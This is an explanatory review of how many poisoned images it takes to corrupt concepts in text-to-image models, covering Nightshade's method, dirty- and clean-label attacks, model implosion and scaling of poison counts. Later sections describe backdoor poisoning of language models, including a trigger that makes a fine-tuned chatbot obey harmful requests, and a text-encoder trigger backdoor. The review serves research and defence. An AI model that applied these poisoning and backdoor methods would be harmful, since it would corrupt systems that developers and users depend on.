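# How many poisoned images does it take to corrupt a concept in a text-to-image model?

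## What does it mean to corrupt a concept, and why might a few hundred images be enough?

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E, generates a picture from a written prompt. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions of captioned images, many of them scraped from the web, with little checking beyond an automatic test of whether the caption fits the image. Anyone who posts pictures online can therefore add to a future model's training data. Doing this deliberately to make the model go wrong is called data poisoning.

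Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago reported in *Nightshade* (2023) that about 100 specially altered images made Stable Diffusion XL draw the wrong thing when a user asked for a chosen object or style. The model's developers had trained it on more than 600 million images. The common view had been that models of this size were safe from poisoning, because the many good images would outweigh a few bad ones.

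### How a model learns from captions

Most of these models are latent diffusion models, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They are trained on small batches of image-caption pairs. An image feature extractor compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, which keeps the content and drops detail that viewers would hardly notice. A text encoder turns the caption into a series of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. The training program then adds random noise to the compressed picture, and a large network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture, the noise level and the encoded caption.

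Training reduces the error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖², where ε is the noise, z_t is the compressed image after t steps' worth of noise, τ(y) is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the network's prediction. Each image-caption pair shifts the network's weights slightly to reduce this error. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, guided by the prompt. A decoder then expands the result to full size.

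This procedure doesn't test whether a caption is true. If the training data pairs pictures of cats with the caption "dog", the network lowers its error by using "dog" as evidence that the noisy image shows a cat.

The network's cross-attention layers connect the words of the caption to the picture. Each layer computes a query vector for each position in the picture, and a key vector and a value vector for each word. It then computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where the rows of Q are the queries, the rows of K are the keys, and d is the dimension of those vectors. This gives a weight for each word at each position, which sets how much of the word's value the layer mixes in there. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) plotted these weights as one map per word in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*. In a picture of a bear and a bird, most of the weight for the word "bear" was on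 the bear.

The same kind of map can show a corrupted concept. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20,000 pairs, 200 of which tied the word "bird" to the visual features of a chandelier. When they prompted the updated model with "a photo of bird", the map for "bird" showed the outline of a chandelier. In another copy, where the poison tied "fish" to bicycles, the map for "bird" still showed a bird. These are single pictures rather than measurements, but they show where the damage is. Developers normally keep the feature extractor and the text encoder fixed while they train the rest, as Ding and colleagues point out, so the poison changes what the network has learned about how those two parts connect, not the parts themselves.

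### Poisoning and backdoors

In this literature, a concept is a word or phrase in a prompt that names an object or a style, such as "dog" or "cubism". The attacker picks a concept to corrupt and usually an unrelated destination concept for the model to draw instead. The attacker's image-caption pairs are called poison samples, and the ordinary pairs in the training set are called clean data.

Shan and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a small number of images to the training set, with any captions, and can run an open-source image model at home. The attacker has no access to the training code or the finished model. The attack targets everyday prompts, so that, for example, every user who asks for a dog gets the wrong animal.

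A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger the attacker chose. The backdoor attacks on diffusion models that Shan and colleagues discuss need far more access than adding images to the training data. The attacker has to alter the denoising steps or the error measure used in training, as an insider or someone distributing a doctored copy of a model could. However, Ding and colleagues mention a later attack, from 2024, that plants a backdoor through training data alone, with long descriptive prompts as triggers. The meaning of a poisoned-image count therefore depends first on whether the attacker can only add images or also controls how the model trains on them.

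Poison also comes in two forms. In a dirty-label attack, the image plainly does not match its caption, such as a photo of a cat labelled "dog". In a clean-label attack, the image appears to match its caption but carries small alterations that mislead the model. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a paper on a later attack, lists Nightshade among the clean-label attacks and notes that the mismatch in dirty-label pairs makes them easier to detect and filter out. The dirty-label attack is crude but is the natural baseline, and Shan's group ran it first.

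### Why the size of the training set misleads

Earlier work on poisoning dealt mostly with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and measured poison as a share of the whole training set. Shan and colleagues cite more than 5% for backdoors in classifiers and 20% for indiscriminate attacks, which aim to make a classifier worse overall. One backdoor attack on a diffusion model needed half the dataset. For 600 million pairs, 5% is 30 million images and 20% is 120 million, more than any ordinary attacker could supply.

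Estimates of the necessary share have since fallen sharply. A 2025 presentation by Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, puts it at about 0.001% for attacks on generative AI. For 600 million pairs, that would be 6,000 images, which is feasible but still far above the Nightshade figure. However, a share of the whole dataset is a poor measure of how many images an attacker needs. Poisoned images of "dog" compete mainly with the clean data for "dog" and closely related words, which is much smaller than the full dataset.

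Any one concept appears in only a tiny part of the training data, which Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. They measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used open collection of 600 million image-caption pairs, counting every valid English noun in the captions as a concept. "Dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions and "fantasy" in 0.04%. More than 92% of the concepts each appear in less than 0.04% of captions.

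Those are word frequencies, the share of captions that contain the word itself. A model also learns about dogs from pictures labelled "puppy", so the group computed a semantic frequency too. They ran each concept through the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and counted two concepts as related if their vectors were less than 4.8 apart, a cut-off based on the distances between synonyms. "Dragon" has a word frequency of 0.049% and a semantic frequency of 0.104%, so related concepts roughly double its clean data. The increase is much smaller for "fantasy", from 0.040% to 0.047%, and much larger for "portrait", from 0.17% to 3.28%. Even so, over 92% of concepts have a semantic frequency below 0.2%.

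Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) independently found the same lopsided distribution in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They searched five image-text datasets for 4,029 concepts, and more than two-thirds of the concepts appeared at almost negligible frequencies. The ranking of common and rare concepts was also similar across the datasets, which suggests that the sparsity comes from the web rather than from LAION in particular.

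Word counts probably also overstate the amount of useful clean data. Udandarao and colleagues found that the image and caption shared no concept in 14% of LAION-Aesthetics pairs. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) found that, on average, only 60% of images whose captions name a particular person or art style showed that person or style.

A small percentage of 600 million is still a lot of images. At 0.1%, "dog" has about 600,000, and the 0.04% line corresponds to 240,000. Shan and colleagues write in their summary that a concept generally has training samples "on the order of thousands". That may be true of much rarer nouns, but it doesn't fit the familiar words in their own table, where even "alien", the rarest of the ten shown, works out to about 52,000. Sparsity reduces the number of images a poisoner has to compete with from hundreds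 of millions to hundreds of thousands, but it doesn't by itself explain why a few hundred poisoned images might be enough.

Separate evidence indicates that a few hundred images can teach a model something new. Verma and colleagues estimated that Stable Diffusion needs 200 to 600 training images to recognisably imitate a face or an art style. The journal version, Verma et al. (2025), *How Many Images Does It Take?*, gives 200 to 700. Retraining a model for every count would have been too expensive, so they compared people and styles that already appeared in the training data at different frequencies, and looked for the count at which imitation began. This works only if the concepts are otherwise alike and every image contributes equally to what the model learns, so the estimate is rough. Learning an unfamiliar face is also easier than overwriting a word the model already knows well, but the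 estimate still makes a poison count in the hundreds less surprising.

### The test models and the meaning of "success"

Shan and colleagues tested their attacks on four models in two training scenarios. One was training from scratch, in which a new model starts from random weights and sees poisoned and clean data together. They trained a latent diffusion model this way on 1 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public dataset of 3.3 million. Its image quality was close to that of a version trained on the full dataset. Training each model from scratch took eight days on one high-end graphics processor, and they say no earlier poisoning study of diffusion models had done this.

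Continued training updates a finished, clean model on more data. Developers often do this because starting over is expensive. The first Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 to train, and developers made several later versions by training earlier ones further. Here the group used Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, which has a different architecture, and mixed the poison into a much smaller batch of new image-text pairs from LAION.

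They attacked 121 concepts in all, 91 of them common objects ("dog", "car", "handbag") and 30 of them art styles ("cubism", "anime").

The attack success rate is the share of generated images judged not to show the requested concept. The default test was to prompt the poisoned model 1,000 times with "a photo of" the object or "a painting in" the style. A classifier built on CLIP assigned each image to one of the 91 objects or 30 styles, and any answer other than the requested concept counted as a success for the attacker. Separately, 185 people recruited online each saw 20 images and rated on a five-point scale how accurately the prompt described each image. The two lowest ratings counted as successes.

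The classifier also rejects up to 8% of images from clean models, so a few percentage points of any classifier result may not be caused by the poison. An image can also count as a success without showing the destination concept. If the attacker wanted cats in place of dogs, a horse would count, as would a distorted image that the classifier labels a sheep. A success rate of 80% therefore means that the model failed to draw a recognisable dog four times in five, but it doesn't show how often the model drew a cat.

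### What plain mislabelling achieves

For the dirty-label attack, Shan and colleagues collected captions that mention the target concept but not the destination, and images that show the destination but not the target, then paired the captions with the images. On a real website, the false caption could go in the alt text, which browsers display only when an image fails to load, so most visitors would never notice it.

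In the model trained from scratch, each concept had on average 2,260 related clean images. With 500 poison samples, the attack succeeded 77% of the time according to the classifier and 82% according to the human raters. With 1,000, it succeeded 92% and 98% of the time. Five hundred samples are only 0.05% of the whole training set, a hundredth of the lowest figure in the old literature, but they equal 22% of the 2,260 clean images they compete with. So the old rule of thumb may have had roughly the right proportion but applied it to the whole training set instead of the images related to the concept.

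That arithmetic doesn't explain the results for the other three models. Before the attack, they had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related images, more than 400 times as many as the small model had. Yet 750 poison samples gave a success rate of about 85% on both measures, and 1,000 raised it above 90%. Even 1,000 samples is only about 0.1% of 986,000. The most likely reason is that, during the update, the poison competes directly only with the clean images in the new batch, while the earlier images affect the model only through what its weights have retained. If so, the number of poison samples needed depends a good deal on the size of the batch, and a figure from continued training is weak evidence about a model trained from scratch on hundreds of millions of pairs.

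The change was also fairly abrupt. In example images from Stable Diffusion XL, with "dog" poisoned towards "cat" and "car" towards "cow", the effect was weak at 500 poisoned samples and obvious at 1,000.

Shan and colleagues tested the attack on 15 objects of varying rarity and found that it worked better on the rarer ones. The success rate correlated closely with semantic frequency but only loosely with word frequency, which is what one would expect if clean pictures of puppies make "dog" harder to corrupt. Fifteen objects is a small sample, but the result supports the idea that clean data for a concept counteracts the poison aimed at it. Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, and the researchers suggest that this is because a style fills the whole picture, while an object takes up only part of it.

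## How does Nightshade bring the number down to about 100?

Plain mislabelling took 750 to 1,000 samples to corrupt a concept in a large, already trained model, and the captions were visibly wrong. Shan and colleagues designed Nightshade to need fewer samples and make them harder to spot. An attacker doesn't know which websites a developer will scrape, or when, so much of the poison they post may never reach a training set. An attack that needs few samples can still work despite that loss, as long as the samples look normal enough to pass a basic check.

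### Making the samples agree

Ordinary pictures of dogs vary a lot. One may be a close-up of a terrier and another a cartoon on a mug, and their captions may be mostly about the owner or the park. Training on such varied pairs shifts the network's weights in different directions, and the shifts partly cancel out, so the network learns slowly from each picture. The dirty-label samples had the same weakness because they paired varied captions with varied pictures of cats. Shan and colleagues offer this as the intuition behind their design and don't measure the shifts directly.

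Nightshade makes the poison samples as alike as possible, so that their effects add up. The attacker first collects real image-caption pairs for the concept "dog", runs each caption through a text encoder, and ranks the captions by how closely their vectors match the direction of the vector for "dog" (their cosine similarity). The attacker then picks the required number at random from the top 5,000, so that a defender can't find the same captions by repeating the selection.

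The attacker then prompts an open-source image model with "a photo of cat" to generate images of the destination concept, rather than collecting real cat photos. For an art style, the prompt is "a painting in style of" followed by the style's name. These "anchor images" show typical cats as the model already draws them. During training, they all change the network in the same direction, and it only has to learn to connect cats with the word "dog", not anything new about cats.

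### Hiding the cat in a picture of a dog

At this point the attacker has generated cats with dog captions, which are potent but easy to spot. The last step replaces each cat with a real photo of a dog, the one that originally came with the caption. Nightshade alters this photo slightly, so that the image feature extractor turns it into nearly the same numbers as the cat. The alteration δ is the solution to:

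min_δ D(F(x + δ), F(x_a)), subject to ‖δ‖ < p

Here x is the dog photo, δ is the set of changes to its pixels, and x_a is one of the generated cats. F is the feature extractor and D is the distance between two of its outputs, so the expression measures how far the altered dog is from the cat after compression. ‖δ‖ is the visible size of the change, and p is the limit on it. In practice, the program minimises the squared distance plus a penalty, which applies only when the change exceeds the limit:

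‖F(x + δ) − F(x_a)‖² + α · max(‖δ‖ − p, 0)

The constant α sets the weight of the penalty. Shan and colleagues set p to 0.07 and measured visible change with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people. The program adjusted each image 500 times, which took an average of 94 seconds per image on one graphics card. At that speed, 100 poison images take about 2.6 hours.

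This works because the network trains only on the compressed picture. A person sees a dog with a caption about a dog, but the network receives something close to a cat with the same caption. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly describes an image that people and standard classifiers still recognise as a dog, but that has moved towards "cat" in the feature space used for training.

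Two results suggest that Nightshade needs fewer samples mainly because it makes them consistent, and that the alteration that hides the poison weakens the attack somewhat. Shan and colleagues adapted Glaze, an earlier tool that shifts the features of an artist's images to stop people from training a local model to copy the artist's style. The adapted Glaze needed about 800 samples, roughly as many as plain mislabelling. Ding and colleagues later found that generated images with false captions did more damage than images disguised with Nightshade's code. Shan and colleagues didn't test the captions and the anchor images separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

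### Success by number of samples

With 50 Nightshade samples, the attack success rate was 70–80%. On Stable Diffusion XL, it reached 85% with 100 samples, 96% with 200 and 97% with 300, as measured by the CLIP classifier. Plain mislabelling needed seven or eight times as many samples to reach 85%.

With 100 Nightshade samples, about 85% of the images from Stable Diffusion XL failed to show what the user had asked for, and those images didn't necessarily show what the attacker wanted. This doesn't support the claim in Shan and colleagues' abstract that fewer than 100 samples can "completely control" the output for a prompt. With 200 samples, the share of wrong images was 96%, but another table in the paper gives 91% for the same model. The researchers don't explain the difference, which may come from averaging over different concepts. "About 100" is a fair estimate of the number of samples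 needed to get most images wrong, but getting nearly all of them wrong took 200 to 300.

The success rate understates the damage in one respect, because some images that the classifier accepted were badly distorted, including a dog with six legs. Human raters judged only 40% of these nominally correct images usable at 25 samples, and 20% at 50. If 20–30% of all images were nominally correct at 50 samples, about 4–6% were both correct and usable. There is no matching figure for a clean model, though, and raters would presumably have rejected some of its images too.

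### Related words, longer prompts and other models

If the poison affected only the exact word, users could avoid it by asking for a "big puppy" instead of a dog. To see how far the damage spread, Shan and colleagues grouped other concepts by how far their text-encoder vectors were from the poisoned one. These are the success rates on Stable Diffusion XL:

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
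|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning one concept with 100 samples also spoiled most images of about 18 closely related concepts. Distant concepts were unharmed, since their failure rate of 5–6% is within the range for a clean model. The damage spreads because "dog" and "puppy" have similar vectors, so changing the network's response to one also changes its response to the other.

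An attacker can widen the poison's spread to other concepts by choosing captions close in meaning to the poisoned concept, whether or not they contain the word for it. With 200 poisoned samples, this raised the success rate on concepts at medium distance from 79% to 90% and lowered it on the poisoned concept by only two percentage points.

Poisoning a concept also damaged the output for some phrases whose vectors were far from its own. In the example images, poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled pictures of dragons and paintings in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, but not those in the style of Van Gogh. Shan and colleagues ran a larger test with 195 artists and 28 art styles. They poisoned a style such as cubism, then gave the model a prompt that named only an artist, such as "a painting by Picasso". With 200 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded 91–96% of the time across the four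 models.

Adding detail to the prompt gave users little protection. The team wrote more than 300 prompts for each concept, varying its setting, viewing angle, colour or artistic style. With 200 poisoned samples on Stable Diffusion XL, the attack succeeded 89–91% of the time for every type of prompt. The success rate stayed above 80% for 20 prompts of more than 30 words, adapted from Midjourney users' prompts. Two attacks could also affect the same image. After the researchers poisoned "dog" towards "cat" and "fantasy art" towards "impressionism", with 100 samples each, a prompt containing both produced a cat in an impressionist style.

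In most of these tests, the attacker made the poison with the target model's own feature extractor. A real attacker may have to use a different model. With 200 samples, the success rate was 87–96% when the two models matched and 72–90% when they didn't. Poison made with Stable Diffusion XL transferred best, at 85–90%, while poison made with the small model trained from scratch did worst against Stable Diffusion XL. An attacker without the target model can still succeed, but may need more than 100 samples to match the results reported for 100.

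### Poisoning many concepts at once

Shan and colleagues also tested what happens when many attackers poison different concepts in the same model. They chose nouns at random from the training data, added 100 poisoned samples for each, and generated 20,000 images from a standard set of captions. They then computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. To calculate it, a recognition network turns each image into a list of features, and the average and spread of those features are compared between the two sets.

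The clean Stable Diffusion XL model had an FID of 15.0. The FID rose to 28.5 with 100 concepts poisoned and 39.6 with 250. The latter is worse than the 35.5 of AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017, and not far from the 49.4 of a program that outputs random noise. Untargeted prompts, such as "a person" or "seashell", also produced noticeably worse images. This general collapse is now known as model implosion. The model trained from scratch was more resistant, with an FID of 29.3 at 250 poisoned concepts and 36.1 at 500.

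At 100 samples per concept, poisoning 250 concepts takes 25,000 images. The paper's main text lists 100,000 clean pairs for the update, which makes poison 20% of the combined data. The appendix lists 50,000 clean pairs, which would make it a third. Either share is as large as earlier research needed to make a classifier worse overall. For the model trained from scratch, 500 concepts would take 50,000 poison images alongside a million clean ones, or just under 5% of the combined data.

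Artists could certainly produce 25,000 images between them. The group reports 250,000 downloads of the Nightshade app in its first five days. But the images would all have to end up in the same fairly small update, so causing implosion is much harder than corrupting a single word.

### Why the whole model fails

Ding and colleagues, most of them also authors of the Nightshade paper, tried to explain why poisoning one concept leaves the rest of the model intact while poisoning hundreds ruins it. They treat training as the task of matching two maps, one of captions and one of images, with the training pairs as fixed points. Their "alignment difficulty" measures how hard a set of N training pairs makes this task:

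AD = (α/N) Σᵢ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − α)/N²) Σᵢ,ₖ |D(xᵢ, xₖ) − D(yᵢ, yₖ)|

Here each x is an image, each y is its caption, and D is the distance between two of them, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The first term is the average mismatch between an image and its own caption, which is large when a cat has the caption "dog". The second term takes the pairs two at a time and measures how much the distance between their images differs from the distance between their captions. It rises if both captions are "dog" but one image shows a dog and the other a cat. The weight α, which is unrelated to the α in Nightshade's penalty, was 0.8, so the first term counts for more.

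Poisoning one concept hardly changes the score, because the increase can't be much larger than α times the share of poison in the data. The network can learn "dog means cat" as easily as it learns anything else. Ding and colleagues checked this by updating five copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with a different poisoned concept that took up 1% of the training data. The copies drew the poisoned concept correctly only 12% of the time, compared with 83% for other concepts, but the wrong images still looked good.

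Alignment difficulty increases with the number of poisoned concepts. The paper proves this for a simplified case in which concepts don't overlap. It conjectures that, beyond some point, the associations conflict too much for the network to learn them, so it produces a blend of images that shows nothing recognisable. The theory doesn't predict where that point is, because it depends on the model and the data.

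In their main experiments, Ding and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, 50,000 training pairs and only 40 poison samples per concept. Citing research that FID is a poor guide to visual quality, they measured the share of images that both matched the prompt and passed an automatic test of visual appeal. The share was 88% for the clean model. Dirty-label poison lowered it to 58% with 100 poisoned concepts, 42% with 250 and 36% with 500. Clean-label poison, which is disguised, lowered it to 66%, 55% and 47%. Clean-label poison needed about 250 concepts to do roughly the same damage as dirty-label poison did with 100.

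The authors attribute this gap to the lower alignment difficulty of clean-label poison, but their figures only loosely fit that explanation. Clean-label poison in 500 concepts did more damage than dirty-label poison in 100, even though its alignment difficulty was slightly lower (0.465 against 0.470). One likely reason for the loose fit is that they calculated the distances with CLIP, whose features Nightshade's alterations barely change. The score would then miss much of the mismatch that the image generator is trained on.

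The same experiments also cast doubt on the effect of very small numbers of samples. When 100 concepts were poisoned with 40 clean-label samples each, the model drew the poisoned concepts correctly 81% of the time and the unpoisoned ones 72% of the time. The attack had damaged the model in general without singling out the targeted words. This is hard to reconcile with the 70–80% success rate that Shan and colleagues reported for 50 samples, but the tests differed. Ding and colleagues used another model, poisoned many concepts at once, and counted an image as correct if it fitted its prompt about as well as most images from a clean model do. Shan and colleagues required the requested object to be the best match out of 91, so a distorted dog could fail their test but pass Ding's. The evidence for a strong effect is therefore firmer for several hundred samples than for 40 or 50.

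With 100 concepts under dirty-label attack, the share of good images also fell in other models, from 89% to 18% in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 88% to 50% in Stable Diffusion XL. Many of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures were a single block of colour. The authors suspect that its decoder, which had extra training on high-quality images, can't interpret meaningless input. The share of good images for unpoisoned concepts fell to just under 40% whether the poisoned words were common or fairly rare.

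A large share of poison doesn't always cause implosion. Ding and colleagues also trained a model on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, and added 3,000 mislabelled images to each of eight classes. Nearly a third of the data was poison, yet the model still drew the two untouched classes correctly 87% of the time. With only ten labels, the network could apparently learn the false associations alongside the true ones. This supports the idea that implosion depends on the number of conflicting associations as well as the amount of poison.

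Later work on Stable Diffusion 1.5 also found that many planted associations interfere with one another. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight simulated attackers poison a model in turn with Nightshade. Accuracy on ordinary prompts fell from 81% with 50 concept pairs to 57% with 500, while the FID hardly changed.

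## Does the figure of 100 carry over to other training sets and other attacks?

Shan and colleagues got the figure of about 100 samples by updating an already trained Stable Diffusion XL model on a small set of new data that included the poison. The paper's main text gives the size of the clean part of that set as 100,000 pairs, but its appendix gives 50,000, so the 100 poisoned samples made up about 0.1% or 0.2% of the set.

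### How many clean images the poison competed with

If "dog" appears in about 0.1% of captions, as in LAION-Aesthetic, a batch of 100,000 pairs contains about 100 clean "dog" images, and a batch of 50,000 contains about 50. The 100 poison samples would therefore roughly equal the clean images in the first case and outnumber them two to one in the second. This is an estimate, because the researchers drew the batch from LAION-5B, the larger collection that LAION-Aesthetic comes from, where word frequencies may differ.

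Clean images with related captions, such as "puppy", also counteract the poison. The concepts tested averaged 986,000 related images in the models' original training data, or about 0.16% of 600 million. The same share of the update batch would be about 160 images, or 80 if the batch was the smaller size. But the number varies widely by word. Based on semantic frequency, the larger batch would contain only about 12 images related to "alien" but nearly 3,300 related to "portrait", so 100 poison samples would far outnumber the clean images for "alien" but equal only 3% of those for "portrait".

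The small batch can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model had already learned each concept from nearly a million images. Those earlier images probably did little to limit the poisoning because they affect an update only through the weights already learned from them.

If that is right, clean data should gradually repair a model once the poisoning stops. Shan and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 2 by poisoning a concept with 500 samples and then training the model further on randomly chosen clean pairs. The attack success rate fell with more clean data, but it was still 84% after 200,000 pairs. This is weaker evidence of persistence than it sounds, because if 0.16% of pairs relate to the average concept, those 200,000 would include only about 330 relevant images, fewer than the 500 poison samples. The test also used five times the usual 100 poison samples.

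### How the number grows with the training set

When a developer trains a model from scratch, the poison has to compete with all the clean data at once. Shan and colleagues measured this effect using the model they had trained from scratch on 1 million pairs. They added clean images related to the target concept and counted how many Nightshade samples they needed for a 90% success rate. The number rose linearly with the amount of related clean data and averaged about 2% of that amount.

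That rule doesn't fit the Stable Diffusion XL result. Two per cent of the 160 or so related images in the update batch is about three poison samples, and two per cent of the 986,000 images from the original training is about 20,000, but the model needed between 100 and 200 to pass 90%. Either the original training gives the model a little protection, or three samples are too few to change a word's meaning however little clean data there is.

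Another of the group's results also suggests that there is a minimum. In the model trained from scratch, the average concept started with 2,260 related images, and 2% of that is 45. Yet 50 Nightshade samples gave a success rate of only 70–80% in the main tests. A straight line that starts above zero would account for this:

N ≈ N₀ + rC

Here N is the number of poison samples needed, C is the number of related clean images, r is the number of extra poison samples needed for each extra clean image, and N₀ is the minimum needed even without competing clean images. N₀ makes up most of N when C is small and little of it when C is large. Shan and colleagues don't propose this formula, but it fits their results better than a flat 2%.

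LAION-Aesthetic has about 600,000 "dog" images, so by the 2% rule it would take about 12,000 poison samples to corrupt "dog" in a model trained on it from scratch. This extrapolates to about 265 times the average number of related images that the test model started with, and the relationship may not stay linear that far. If part of the 2% comes from a fixed minimum number of samples, the true figure could be lower. With related words included in the count, the same rule gives about 1,400 samples for "alien" and nearly 400,000 for "portrait".

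Twelve thousand images are still only 0.002% of LAION-Aesthetic. One graphics card could make them in about 13 days at Nightshade's average speed. It would be harder to get them all into the same training set, with the same concept poisoned towards the same destination. The attack is more practical for a name that appears in few pictures, especially if one organisation publishes many of them. Shan and colleagues suggest, for example, that Disney could poison its own images of Cinderella.

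### Why a fixed number was enough in language models

Research on language models seems to contradict the linear relation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. A hundred documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

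The larger models might have needed no extra poisoned documents because they learn more from each example. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text, the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. The number of poisoned documents still mattered much more than their share of the data.

However, the task was very different from changing what "dog" means. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the finished model wrote gibberish after that phrase but normal text otherwise. Ordinary documents would hardly ever contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model almost no evidence against the false association. In the formula, C for the trigger stays close to zero and N stays close to N₀, however large the training set. A larger collection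 of images includes more correctly captioned dogs, so C for "dog" grows with the training set. The two findings are therefore compatible, although neither group tested them together.

Souly and colleagues suspect that there is a minimum because a model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data before it learns the new behaviour. When they packed many poisoned examples into each training step, the model needed more of these examples in total.

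In a further experiment, the team fine-tuned an existing chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on a small, specialised dataset to make it obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The dataset contained equal numbers of harmful requests with the trigger, followed by compliance, and harmful requests without it, followed by refusal. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the dataset. The model did see examples of the opposite behaviour here, but it could use the trigger to tell the two cases apart reliably. An attack on the word "dog" has no such signal, because poisoned and clean captions use the same word.

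An earlier image-data experiment, described in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), also fits this pattern. The attack was on a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, that had been trained on 400 million image-text pairs. With 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of the data, the attack changed the model's label for a targeted image 60% of the time. The target was a particular picture rather than a whole category, so little clean data contradicted the poison. However, CLIP doesn't generate images, and changing one picture's label is a much narrower goal than changing every picture of a dog that a model generates.

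The closest recent test on image generators is by Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*. They weren't studying an attack. They wanted to know how unsafe images in the training data, such as violence and nudity, affect what a model draws. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on different datasets and gave each version 9,000 prompts designed to elicit unsafe images, along with 1,000 safe ones. Three of the datasets show whether the number or the share of unsafe images matters more:

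| Training images | Unsafe images | Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

With the share of unsafe images held at 1.2%, an eightfold difference in their number had no statistically significant effect. With the number held at 96,000, the model trained on the smaller dataset produced clearly more unsafe images. Every version trained for the same number of steps, so training on a smaller dataset repeated each image more often. To check whether this repetition was responsible, the researchers trained a version with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. Its unsafe output barely changed, from 18.4% to 18.8%.

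These results support the idea that clean data dilutes the effect of other data in image generators, as the linear relation implies. They don't show how many samples would corrupt a single word. With no unsafe training images, 16.6% of the output was unsafe. Raising the share of unsafe images to 9.6%, the highest tested, increased that figure by just under ten percentage points. Unsafe images are a broad category, and nobody had given them false captions to change a word's meaning. The pattern was less clear in a dataset of 100,000 images, where a 1.2% share led to 23.5% unsafe output. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in such a small set.

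### A backdoor made from text prompts

Sample counts mean something different when the attacker controls the training process. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) alters only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which Nightshade leaves unchanged. The attacker then passes off the altered encoder as the original and relies on other people to download it.

The method starts with two identical copies of the encoder. One copy, the "teacher", stays fixed, while the other, the "student", learns the backdoor. The trigger can be a single character, such as a Cyrillic "о", which looks the same as a Latin "o" but has a different computer code. The training program adjusts the student to reduce two losses, or measures of error:

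- The backdoor loss compares the student's output for a prompt containing the trigger with the teacher's output for a prompt of the attacker's choice. Reducing it makes the student treat, say, a request for a boat on a lake as a request for the singer Rick Astley.
- The utility loss compares the two encoders' outputs for ordinary prompts. Reducing it keeps the student's normal behaviour close to the original, so that users don't notice the change.

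The program adds the two losses after multiplying the backdoor loss by 0.1. In a variant of the attack, the trigger changes only one feature of the picture, for example by making it black and white.

This attack used 6,400 poisoned prompts to plant one backdoor, although some accounts describe it as needing very few samples. The program ran 100 training steps with 64 poisoned prompts in each, which took only about 100 seconds on a single graphics card. Struppek and colleagues tested up to 25,600 samples and found no further improvement beyond 3,200. That isn't a minimum, though, because only one of their measures, the similarity of the encoder's outputs for different prompts containing the trigger, improved noticeably as they added samples.

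These samples were text prompts, not images. The program made them by inserting the trigger into existing captions, so the attacker could easily produce thousands. The researchers mainly measured how closely the encoder's outputs and the resulting pictures matched the attacker's chosen prompt, and didn't report the kind of attack success rate used for Nightshade. So neither 3,200 nor 25,600 is comparable with Nightshade's 100.

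### From five images to three thousand

Two other attacks do use poisoned images, but their counts differ by a factor of hundreds. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023), Wu, Yu and colleagues made Stable Diffusion 2 produce hateful memes in response to harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat". They tried sets of 5, 10, 20 and 50 poison samples. Twenty were enough for all four memes they tested, and five were enough in some cases. With five samples, the average similarity between the output and the intended meme was 77% for one meme but 53% for another.

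These counts are so low because the attacker in this study fully controls the fine-tuning. In the basic attack, the poison was the entire fine-tuning dataset, so there were no new pictures of real cats to offset it, and the model went through it 40 times. Prompts for dogs, trucks and aeroplanes also began to produce images resembling the meme. For one meme, 20 samples raised the model's FID on ordinary prompts from 40 to 92, which indicates much worse images overall.

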